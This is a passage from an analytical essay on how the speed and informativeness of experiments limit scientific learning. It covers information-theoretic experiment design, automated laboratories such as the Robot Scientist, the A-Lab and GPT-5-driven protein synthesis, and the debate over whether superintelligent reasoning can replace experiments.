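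*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that calculates the EIG more directly. Its score for an experiment is the sum of the information expected about which equation is right and about the constants in each equation. For example, a drug that slows an enzyme may compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or attach to another part of the enzyme. The equations for these two mechanisms can fit the first measurements equally well. Adding a large amount of the molecule distinguishes them, because it overwhelms a competing drug but not one attached elsewhere.

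Yuh and colleagues' system had the lowest final prediction error on all four benchmarks, including ChemBench, and found the exact equation more often than the alternatives did. All the systems used the same language model, Claude Opus 5.5. On three of the benchmarks, the researchers hid the variable names and the task description, so the language model had fewer clues for recalling a textbook equation. Scoring both kinds of information worked better than scoring either alone. They also tested a score that counts only information useful for predicting results at chosen conditions.

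All four benchmarks are simulations, each based on an equation someone wrote. They are therefore weaker evidence about domains where no short equation exists, or where the language model would have to propose a kind of mechanism nobody has described.

### Predicting what evidence will show

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test that uses real biological data. Its benchmark contains 96,000 hypotheses, already tested in published data, about how drugs affect gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. For each hypothesis, a model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true.

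Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the true one higher about 75% of the time. But their stated probabilities were generally too low, and by a standard measure of accuracy they did no better than answering 50% every time. They also reacted too strongly to individual results. Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, to give accurate probabilities. The best version rated the true hypothesis higher 82% of the time and clearly did better than answering 50% every time.

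They used these probabilities to choose experiments. The program started with a hypothesis and 16 related experiments whose results were hidden. For each experiment, a second trained model generated one hypothetical result in which the experiment's own hypothesis held and one in which it did not. The first model estimated how each result would change the probability of the main hypothesis, and the program revealed the result of the experiment with the highest expected information gain (EIG).

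The first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice and 0.062 for the best model that was simply prompted to pick one. Using real results from the training data instead of imagined ones yielded 0.131 bits, so the imagined results were good enough for choosing experiments. The trained model did no better than the others when simply prompted to pick, so in this test accurate probabilities helped only when the program used them to calculate the EIG.

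The advantage over prompted frontier models may be smaller than these figures suggest. Igoe and colleagues measured the bits with a version of their own trained model, which favours a method that chooses experiments using closely related beliefs. Measured by the probability given to the correct answer, their method needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice, but was only slightly ahead of prompted Claude Opus 5. On the data about drugs and gene activity, the two were statistically tied even in bits. The study also treated all experiments as requiring equal resources. A laboratory would have to weigh the 0.155 bits against the weeks or money needed for each result.

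## Waiting time, parallel experiments and automated laboratories

The rate r in the limit on learning time depends on how many experiments run at once and how long each one takes. A farm that harvests 100 test plots once a year and a workshop that finishes a test every three or four days both complete about 100 experiments a year. But the workshop can use each result to choose its next test, while the farm has to choose all 100 before it sees any result. A round is a group of experiments that start together, before any of their results are in. If each round takes a fixed time, the number of rounds determines how long the learner waits.

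### Trading experiments for rounds

A seed company wants to find the strongest salt water in which a new barley variety still sprouts. It has 1,023 solutions of increasing strength. The seeds are known to sprout in plain water, so the limit is either plain water or one of the solutions, which gives 1,024 possibilities. To test a solution, the company waters a tray of seeds with it and waits a week. If the seeds sprout, the limit is at that strength or higher, and if they don't, it is lower. Suppose the result is always right.

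To get the answer in one week, the company has to test all 1,023 solutions. If it skipped number 500 and the seeds sprouted in number 499 but not in 501, it could not tell whether the limit was 499 or 500.

With two weeks, the company can test every 32nd solution in the first week, which takes 31 trays and leaves 32 possible positions. It can then identify the right one with another 31 trays in the second week, for a total of 62. With five weeks, three trays a week are enough, because each round cuts the number of positions to a quarter, from 1,024 to 256, 64, 16, 4 and 1. With ten weeks, the company can use one tray a week and halve the number of positions each time.

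| Rounds (weeks) | Trays per round | Total trays | Average information per tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 0.01 bits |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 0.16 bits |
| 3 | 9 or 10 | 28 | 0.36 bits |
| 4 | 4 or 5 | 19 | 0.53 bits |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0.67 bits |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 bit |

In general, a round of k trays divides the remaining positions into k + 1 groups, so m rounds can find one position among N if

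**(k + 1)ᵐ ≥ N.**

Halving the number of rounds therefore requires squaring k + 1. Going from 3 trays a week to 31 saves the company three weeks, but going from 31 to 1,023 saves only one more week.

The best compromise depends on prices. If a tray costs $20 and each week of delay costs $100, four rounds are cheapest, at $780 in total. One round would cost $20,560 and ten rounds $1,200.

### When no test depends on an earlier result

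The paint laboratory can use a single round of ten tests to find the one additive in 1,024 that stops yellowing. It gives each additive a different ten-digit binary number, as in the plan for finding the causal links among 16 variables, and mixes one batch for each digit from the additives that have a 1 in that place. It puts all ten batches under the light in the same week. A batch stays white if the right additive has a 1 in that place and yellows if it has a 0, so the ten results give the additive's number.

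The barley company can't do this, because a tray only shows whether the limit is above or below one concentration. No single tray can show whether the last binary digit of the limit is 1. Both problems require 10 bits of information and use tests with two outcomes, but the other problem takes one week with ten tests, while the barley problem takes ten weeks. The times differ because different tests are available, which the counting bound doesn't account for.

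### What adapting gains when results are noisy

When tests are noisy, early results can help a learner decide both what to test next and when to stop. Naghshvar and Javidi (2012), in *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing*, calculate the value of each decision separately. They measure loss as in their later work and again let the penalty for a wrong answer grow.

Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough always helps. To leading order, a plan with a fixed number of tests needs at least twice as many tests, on average, as one that can stop early, even if neither plan's choice of tests depends on earlier results. The fixed plan has to include enough tests for an unlucky run of results, while the flexible plan requires those extra tests only when results are unlucky.

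Using results to choose the next test helps only in some problems. If the same fixed mix of tests is best whichever hypothesis is true, adapting gains nothing to leading order. Otherwise, the gain grows with the logarithm of the penalty for a wrong conclusion. In a numerical example with two hypotheses and two noisy measurements, a learner that chooses its measurements in advance but can stop early needs about 31% more measurements than one that also adapts its choices. If it also fixes the number in advance, it needs about 3.3 times as many.

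A learner doesn't need to adapt often to get this gain. To leading order, it is enough to start with tests that can separate every pair of hypotheses and later switch to Chernoff's rule.

Like Chernoff's proof, this result neglects the number of hypotheses, so it applies more to confirming an answer than to finding one. In the barley problem, where the tests are reliable, the company uses adaptation only to find the answer. Naghshvar and Javidi also count tests rather than time. If each test takes a year, a fixed batch with 3.3 times as many tests that finishes in one year may well be the better plan.

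### Processes with a minimum duration

More equipment can shorten a queue, but it can't make a biological or chemical process run faster. Yeast cultures may need a day to grow. Laboratory mice usually live for two to three years, so a study of whether a drug extends their lives takes about that long. Measuring how many cancer patients survive for five years takes five years from the day the last patient starts treatment.

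Clinical trials combine several such waits. According to the US Food and Drug Administration, phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, typically last several months. Phase 2 trials typically last several months to two years, and phase 3 trials, which test whether the treatment works in large groups, last one to four years. If the three phases run one after another, they can take more than six years, not counting the laboratory work beforehand or the regulator's review afterwards.

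Adding patients shortens some of these waits. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in late July 2020 and announced the final efficacy result in mid-November. They had enrolled more than 43,000 people during an epidemic, and their final analysis needed only about 170 infections. With half as many participants, those infections would have taken roughly twice as long to accumulate. But more participants could not have shortened the three weeks between doses, or the further week before infections counted towards the result. The regulator also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose.

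### Faster substitutes for slow outcomes

Researchers often replace a slow outcome with something they can measure sooner, which in medicine is called a surrogate endpoint. A cancer trial may measure how long a tumour takes to start growing again instead of how long patients live, and a trial of a heart drug may measure cholesterol instead of heart attacks.

Suppose half of all candidate drugs for a disease work, and a trial takes five years to show whether a given drug works. A blood marker gives an answer after six months and is right for 80% of the drugs that work and 80% of those that don't. The marker provides 0.28 bits about whether the drug works, or 0.56 bits per year, while the trial provides 0.2 bits per year. The marker is therefore much faster for narrowing down a long list of drugs.

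The blood marker trial cannot replace the long trial, though. Repeating the paint test made the answer more reliable because its errors, which occurred 10% of the time, were random. But if a drug changes the marker without changing the disease, the marker will be wrong in every repetition. Ten marker trials of that drug may then provide no more than the original 0.28 bits.

The best-known example of such a failure involves two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide. Patients with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs suppress those beats, so doctors prescribed them to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then took about 1,500 patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned each to a drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the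 743 on placebo.

Slow feedback also matters for training AI systems. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included it in a 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Her "effective horizon length" is the amount of experience a system has to process, on average, before its developers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. In her model, the computation needed for training grows in proportion to this length, so a horizon of an hour requires 3,600 times as much computation as a horizon of a second. She considered horizons from about a second to years, which made horizon length one of the largest uncertainties in the forecast. Her model treats slow feedback as something that increases the computation needed, which better chips can help with, but better chips can't shorten a physical process such as the week that barley takes to sprout.

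### The Robot Scientist

Automation can increase r by running more experiments or b by choosing better ones. According to King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), an AI system first controlled laboratory equipment directly in 1990, in work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues. King reserves the term "self-driving laboratory" for systems that also choose the experiments and interpret the results, so each result can influence the next choice.

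King helped build one of the earliest systems of this kind, the Robot Scientist. Its test task was to work out which enzymes certain yeast genes are responsible for. The robot took yeast strains that each lacked one gene, added one or two nutrients, and checked whether the yeast grew. If a nutrient restored growth, the missing gene probably affected a step in making that nutrient.

Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes a task with eight genes and nine nutrients. Each gene could be tested in 45 experiments, 9 with a single nutrient and 36 with a pair, for a total of 360. The robot could run one experiment for each of four genes every 48 hours, including about 6 hours of preparation and at least 24 hours of growth, so running all 360 would have taken more than 180 days. In simulations, five well-chosen rounds, or ten days, were enough to solve the task for most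 of the genes.

King, Whelan and colleagues (2004), in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*, compared three ways of choosing experiments. The Robot Scientist's own strategy was to weigh what each experiment could rule out against its cost. This cost a third as much as choosing the cheapest experiment first and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. It was also competitive with human performance. Since all three strategies used the same robot, the savings came from better choices rather than more experiments.

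The hundredfold saving over random choice was in cost, and the saving in the number of experiments was likely much smaller, because the nutrients differed so much in price. The most expensive one had a relative cost of 9,375, against 10 for the cheapest, and it appeared in 9 of the 45 possible experiments for each gene, so a random choice included it one time in five. Much of the cost saving probably came from avoiding this nutrient.

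The task was also to rediscover answers that biologists already knew. For five of the eight genes, more than one candidate enzyme remained. The nutrients needed to rule out any more were not available, so neither better choices of experiment nor a faster robot could have narrowed the list further.

### Acceleration factors

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews how much automated laboratories gain from their choice of experiments. It uses the acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the laboratory's algorithm needs. A factor of 6 means the algorithm needs a sixth as many experiments. The factor measures only the gain from choosing experiments, not the speed of the robots.

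The median acceleration factor was 6, and the range was 1.3 to 100. A random search needs about 69 experiments to have a 50% chance of finding a recipe in the best 1%. With an acceleration factor of 6, a search would need about 12 experiments for the same chance.

Most of these comparisons measured algorithms against random sampling, but few researchers pick experiments at random. In the only listed comparison with human experts, the algorithm found the best temperature for a synthesis in 10 trials and the experts needed 13 or 14, a factor of 1.3. That problem had only one variable, and algorithms tend to gain more when there are many.

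Another study in the review compared an algorithm with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists had 15% higher yields over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken them on average by the fifteenth. Within 50 experiments, it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. These results fit the idea that experts start with a better prior and that the algorithm uses later results more efficiently.

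The factor also depends on the target. In a search for tough 3D-printed structures, the same algorithm's factor was 18 when the target was the best result from a grid of tests and 56 when it was the best result the algorithm had found. Only 7 of the 33 factors came from running a separate physical campaign for each method. The others came from simulations or from replaying existing data. The factor of 100, for instance, came from a simulated search for better metal films, in which the algorithm needed 100 samples to match 10,000 random ones.

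Nearly all of these laboratories were looking for the best recipe, which is easier than finding out why it works. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that parallel instruments, easier tests, substitute measures or uncounted human work can raise acceleration factors like these even while the number of confirmed findings per unit of resources falls.

### GPT-5 and cell-free protein synthesis

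Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins with the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The yield depends on the amount of each of the many ingredients in the reaction mixture. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 design mixtures, which Ginkgo's robots then tested. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures. After each round, GPT-5 received the results and designed the next set of plates.

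The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best mixture made a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram for the best previously published recipe. The concentration of protein was also 27% higher.

A reaction usually incubated for 20 hours, so running 36,000 one after another would take about 82 years. Running them in parallel removed almost all of that wait. The rounds were still slow, averaging a month each, though the last three together took only two months. Between rounds, staff bought chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested and improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science and says that autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. In this project, automation increased the size of each round far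 more than the number of rounds.

It is much harder to tell how much GPT-5's choices contributed. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with random mixtures, a conventional algorithm or human experts. The largest jump in performance came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the preprint describing the previous best recipe, and the laboratory also introduced its improved DNA and extract.

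Part of the saving also came from ingredients that GPT-5 did not vary. Bacterial extract and DNA accounted for more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe. The new protocol's standard reaction used less of both, with 25% extract instead of 30% and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7. At the old yield, these smaller amounts alone would have cut the cost by about $136 per gram, roughly half of the total reduction. The mixtures still had to produce more protein from less extract, and GPT-5 may deserve much of the credit for that. It had also proposed several ingredients of the earlier recipe, including ribose, before it received the preprint.

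The project also shows how a substitute measure can mislead. The robots screened mixtures in tiny wells, but the final comparison used 2-millilitre tubes, where the reactions probably get more oxygen. Two of the best mixtures each produced 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes, but 0.29 and 0.72 in the wells. The well results alone would have strongly favoured the second mixture, but the first was slightly cheaper per gram.

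### The A-Lab and its disputed materials

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them in one of four furnaces and measure the product with X-rays, whose scattering pattern depends on how the atoms are arranged. Chemistry World reported the original 2023 claim that the laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, running 21 experiments a day.

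Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed to "very serious problems" with the analysis. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then examined the work with colleagues. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), argued that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. One of their main objections was that the predictions did not account for disorder. The predictions assumed that each element occupies its own fixed positions in a crystal, but in many real materials two elements share the same positions at random. Many of the supposed discoveries were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder.

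Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded to such criticism in *Author Correction*, acknowledging the concerns about identification and novelty. Their corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), reports 36 successes among 57 targets. It classifies four more targets as inconclusive because their X-ray patterns are too similar to those of other known materials. It also describes the targets as new to the lab, meaning that they were absent from the data used to train the lab's recipe software, which is a much weaker claim than being new to science.

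Even on the corrected figures, better choice of experiments accounts for only a small part of the result. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, and 30 of its 36 successes came from recipes that software had proposed by analogy with published syntheses. Those successes depended on prior knowledge and on robots that could test many recipes quickly. The active-learning system, which used the laboratory's own failures to propose new recipes, improved the yield of nine targets, six of which had not formed before. It did so partly by recording which pairs of substances react, so that it could skip recipes that would lead to the same intermediate products as an earlier one. This reduced the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%.

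The A-Lab also saved time by holding samples at high temperature for only four hours. Slow reactions contributed to 11 of its 17 clear failures. When the researchers ground some of the failed samples again by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, two of the missing compounds formed.

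## How far knowledge, reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

The A-Lab could skip some recipes because its earlier failures already showed that they would not work. A cleverer system might save many more experiments in this way, but information theory limits how much reasoning can get out of existing results. Let W be a fact about the world, X the data a learner has, and Y anything it computes from X. The data-processing inequality states that

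**I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),**

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity provides about another. The vapour test on the battery pack provided 0.18 bits about the fault on average, so no analysis of the test result alone can provide more.

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of a man who tells you that he has three siblings, and that the first is male and the second female. No system, however intelligent, could work out the sex of the third, because the statement doesn't contain that information. The missing bit can only come from new data, such as family photographs.

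Background knowledge counts as data here. A system that guesses well from very little evidence must have learned something relevant earlier or had it built in, and the essay argues that such knowledge must always have a source.

### Unused information in existing data

The inequality doesn't account for how hard it is to extract the information. A map determines the shortest round trip through its cities, so B is zero, but 20 cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ trips. A computer that checked a billion per second would need almost two years. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* uses this problem to argue that some answers remain out of reach even when the data contain them, but its practical limit of a couple of hundred cities is too low. Mathematicians have found provably shortest trips through tens of thousands of locations, using algorithms that rule out most trips without checking each one. Better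 reasoning can therefore make a large difference even when it adds no information.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that takes limited computing into account. By this measure, computation can increase information. For example, an encrypted letter contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can use it only after someone decrypts it.

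In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They trained language models to predict how a row of 64 black or white cells would look after changing 48 times according to a fixed rule. The models learned the pattern almost at once for one rule and made no progress for another. For a third, they kept improving as they received more computing power, because the rule produced complicated but partly predictable patterns. All three rules fit on one line, and an observer that knew the rule and had unlimited computing power would have nothing to learn from the examples.

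A model can predict its data well and still miss the law behind them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict the positions of orbiting planets accurately. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravitation. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), investigates how the assumptions built into a model affect what it learns. It notes that the failure persisted with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data. More data of the same kind did not help, although Newton had found the law with far less.

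### Yudkowsky's falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that people use only a tiny part of the information they receive. His 2008 story *That Alien Message* is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second, and stop after seven weeks, or about 4.2 million bits. Scientists study the pattern for years and arrive at two main theories, that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or that it is the output of a simple computer program. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and people eventually understand the senders' physics well enough to outwit them.

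Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

He accepts that one more bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, but argues that this limit may be far higher than people assume. Three frames from an ordinary webcam take up about 22 million bits before compression, while the equations of general relativity fit on a postcard.

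In the story, brilliant people reasoned for ten years and still could not decide between two theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, about two minutes of flickering, were enough to reject one of them, and the third picture forced a major revision of the other. Yudkowsky made up these events, so they are not evidence, but they fit the view that reasoning can produce good hypotheses but choosing between them takes new data.

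### titotal's reply

In a detailed reply published in 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal accepted that the first few frames would rule out a vast number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, a superintelligence could infer that it is a solid three-dimensional object, and from a third frame it could infer that the apple is accelerating. After that, each new frame mostly repeats the previous ones, and by frame 21 the system has little left to learn from watching the apple fall.

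The apple also gives misleading evidence about gravity. Newton's theory implies that any two masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly approach each other. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple by about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's figure is a tenth of this because it omits division by the apple's mass.) Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s, but he needed balls weighing up to about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out air currents.

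Many theories other than Newton's explain the apple's fall. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. To explain the fall with Newton's theory, the system has to assume that an object outside the picture is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple.

Even a system that made this assumption could not determine how gravity depends on distance. Under Newton's inverse-square law, gravity one metre higher up is weaker by about one part in 3 million, and under an inverse-cube law it would be weaker by about one part in 2 million. A webcam can't detect either difference. The effects that first separated Einstein's theory from Newton's are also tiny. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, which is about a hundredth of a degree, and the sun bends passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds.

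titotal had illustrated the post with a picture of an apple and one of grass, and asked readers how a superintelligence might derive general relativity from them. Near the end, it turns out that both pictures are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

### Considering a theory and establishing it

titotal attacks a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made. The reply takes him to mean that a superintelligence would consider Newton's theory very probable after three frames, and general relativity fairly probable after one frame each of the apple and the grass. Yudkowsky only claimed that general relativity would be under consideration.

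That weaker claim is easy to defend, but it gives little indication of how many experiments a system needs. Yudkowsky's standard for ideal reasoning is Solomonoff induction, in which a learner considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. No real computer can do this in full, but a learner that could would have general relativity among its hypotheses before it saw the first frame.

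Some readers of titotal's post argued that a superintelligence might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory. The two theories predict practically the same motion for a falling apple, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the frames don't change the relative odds the AI started with. If general relativity took 20 more bits to write down, it would start out about a million times less probable than Newton's theory and remain so after a million frames, although data on Mercury's orbit would quickly reverse the ranking.

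Other readers pointed out that besides an object's motion, a picture records shadows, reflections and colours. These carry information about light, which might lead to Maxwell's equations and from there to relativity. It is hard to say how far an ideal reasoner could get this way. But an ordinary webcam reduces the spectrum of light at each point to three numbers, and by the data-processing inequality, no amount of reasoning can recover the information the camera discarded.

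Thinking of the right theory early reduces the number of experiments needed. Einstein's theory predicted that the sun would bend starlight twice as much as Newton's theory predicted, so measuring the bending could distinguish between them. Astronomers made this measurement during the solar eclipse of 1919. Without Einstein's theory, few people would have had a reason to make it, and the result would have been harder to interpret.

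### How much evidence Einstein had

In the 2007 essay *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein may have been justified in being certain of general relativity before the eclipse that tested it. Picking out one theory from 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, and raising its probability to 99% takes only about seven more. Einstein needed a great deal of evidence to arrive at the right equations. Because people use evidence inefficiently, he probably had much more than the minimum, and enough to be nearly sure.

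The economist Robin Hanson objected that most theorists who feel sure of a theory are wrong, so Einstein may have been one of many confident theorists and happened to be right. Suppose the evidence provides 20 bits, which narrows 100 million theories down to about 100, and 100 physicists each pick one of those at random. There is a 63% chance that at least one physicist is right, though none has reason to be more than 1% confident. A correct guess is this likely only because the evidence had already ruled out nearly all the theories. Hanson's objection therefore weakens Yudkowsky's conclusion about confidence more than his claim that Einstein needed a lot of evidence.

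In *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity* (2015), the physicist Lee Smolin stresses that the phenomena general relativity is now known for were all unknown in 1915, and that most had not occurred to anyone. But Einstein had a large body of earlier measurements to work with. Experiments on electricity and light had led to special relativity, and very precise tests had found that different materials fall at the same rate. Mercury's unexplained motion, which astronomers had measured over many decades, gave him a way to check his equations.

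Einstein's later work shows why even excellent reasoning needs checking. In 1917 he found that his equations did not allow a static universe filled with matter, so he added a term to make one possible. In 1929 Edwin Hubble's observations of distant galaxies showed that the universe is expanding. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses the episode as an example of a theory implying more than its creator realized. Einstein had derived a correct and surprising conclusion by calculation alone, but he rejected it until observations confirmed it.

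Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI systems can reason like this. According to the news report *DeepMind CEO*, developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions one recent attempt, *Machina Mirabilis*, and also suggests placing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws. A system that passed the 1911 test would still have had some help from hindsight, because the examiners chose that date knowing that a person derived the theory soon afterwards with little further evidence. Nobody knows which of today's open questions can be answered with so little new evidence.

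### Six ways to save experiments

The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* The page concedes that a very fast thinker would spend much of its time waiting for results. It compares this to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, but no vehicle can cut it below the hour spent in the shop. The page then lists six ways a superhuman AI could reduce its need for experiments.

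| Method | Effect on the limit | What can prevent it from working |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer in existing observations | Lowers B | The observations may not contain it |
| Find a faster test that is about as reliable | Raises r | Some processes have a minimum duration |
| Run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel | Raises r but lowers b | The tests may all make the same error |
| Combine many tests and untangle the results | Raises b | The parts may interfere with each other |
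| Build devices that run experiments faster | Raises r | Someone has to develop and test the devices |
| Build something that works under each of the ten best guesses | Lowers the B needed to act | All ten guesses may be wrong |

All six are consistent with the data-processing inequality, and people already use most of them. The first could save the most time, because it replaces experiments with computing. But it only lets a learner use information it already has, so it can't help with the missing sibling.

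The third method can work very well. Suppose a reliable test takes ten weeks, and a quick one takes one week but is wrong 30% of the time. If a laboratory runs 11 quick tests side by side and their errors are independent, the majority result is right 92% of the time. Shared errors, like those of the blood marker, would remove this advantage. Checking for them usually requires comparing some quick results with slow ones.

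The page's examples of the fifth method are an imagined bacterium that makes a whole set of drugs at once and another that responds to radio signals from an AI. Developing either organism would itself be a research project with slow experiments. The Human Genome Project is a real case. Researchers finished it two years early and $300 million under budget, mapping most of the genome in the last two years. Better methods and equipment greatly increased r, but researchers still had to read the DNA.

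The sixth method is to act without knowing the answer. If ten theories are equally probable, engineers can build a device that works under all of them without first obtaining the 3.3 bits needed to identify the right one. The page uses GPS as its example. The test satellite that engineers launched in 1977 had a correction for relativity that they could switch on from the ground, though the page says that GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that took Einstein's theory into account and one that didn't. The engineers let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days and found that it gained about 38 microseconds per day, close to what Einstein's theory predicted. Only then did they turn on the correction. The design let them launch before settling the question, but they still had to do the experiment.

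The page also argues that people could have accepted general relativity without waiting for the eclipse, since it already explained Mercury's orbit. It puts the wait at eight years, which is correct only counting from 1911. Einstein had predicted the bending of light by then, but his figure was half the correct one. He corrected it in 1915 by developing the theory further, without new measurements of starlight. The example supports the claim that more thought can replace some experiments, but it also shows that even a brilliant theorist's prediction can be wrong.

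### Kelly's objection and AlphaFold

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, has argued since 2008 against the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he called "thinkism" in an essay of the same name on his blog, The Technium. His main examples are cancer and ageing. He writes that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the existing literature, because most of the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things, he adds, take days, months or years, because thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism.

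Kelly expects AI to accelerate science, and his critics accept that it will have to wait for some results. They disagree about how large B still is once a superhuman reasoner has read everything. Neither Kelly nor the book's website gives an estimate. Kelly set out to refute the idea that AI could make discoveries within a day, and his argument against it is convincing, but it doesn't show whether a superhuman system would take two years or fifty to cure a disease.

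Kelly quoted and rejected a prediction that a new superintelligence would solve protein folding for artificial proteins within hours. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades the only reliable way to find the shape was to measure it, which could take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins in a contest whose organizers withheld the measured structures. Most of its predictions were about as accurate as measurements. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

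DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 experimentally determined protein structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that researchers have been filling since 1971. At a commonly estimated $100,000 per structure, replacing those measurements would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares a protein with related ones from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are often close to each other in the folded protein. When few relatives are known, the predictions are much less accurate.

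AlphaFold extracted information from existing experiments that nobody had been able to use before. This is strong evidence that existing data can contain answers to a huge number of open questions. But it does not show that the same is true of ageing, which has no comparable archive of standardized measurements. Knowing a protein's shape also leaves other questions open, such as whether a drug that binds to it will help a patient.

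### Mathematics and games

In mathematics, the axioms determine what follows from them, so B is zero for a learner with unlimited computing. Checking a proof is also a computation, so a system can propose an argument, find the error and try again without waiting for a physical experiment. The same is true of chess. Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength using only the rules and games against itself. The short list of rules already implied all the knowledge of openings and tactics that its network stores in megabytes of data.

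This helps explain why AI has recently progressed so quickly in mathematics. When the research institute Epoch AI released the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a corrected version. Epoch has since declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch cut the set from 50 problems to 43, but this explains little of the difference. The problems have known answers, so graders can check the results without relying on the system's developer.

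Research results are harder to verify. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), many of the papers come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Anyone can run that check, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even in mathematics, checking results can take longer than producing them, but it requires computing and experts' attention, not physical experiments.

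### When a simulation can replace an experiment

A simulation is a computation on what its makers know or assume, so the data-processing inequality applies to it too. It can reveal consequences they had not worked out, but not whether their assumptions are true.

Suppose the owner of the fish farm wants to know whether filtering the water would reduce leftover food, and simulates the tanks instead of filtering them. Filtering will help in the simulation if the programmer assumes that cloudiness causes leftovers, and make no difference if the programmer assumes that warmth causes both cloudiness and leftovers. Both versions of the simulation match the farm's existing records, so even a thousand simulated trials would only reproduce the programmer's assumption. The same problem applies to titotal's apple, which falls however the animator chose.

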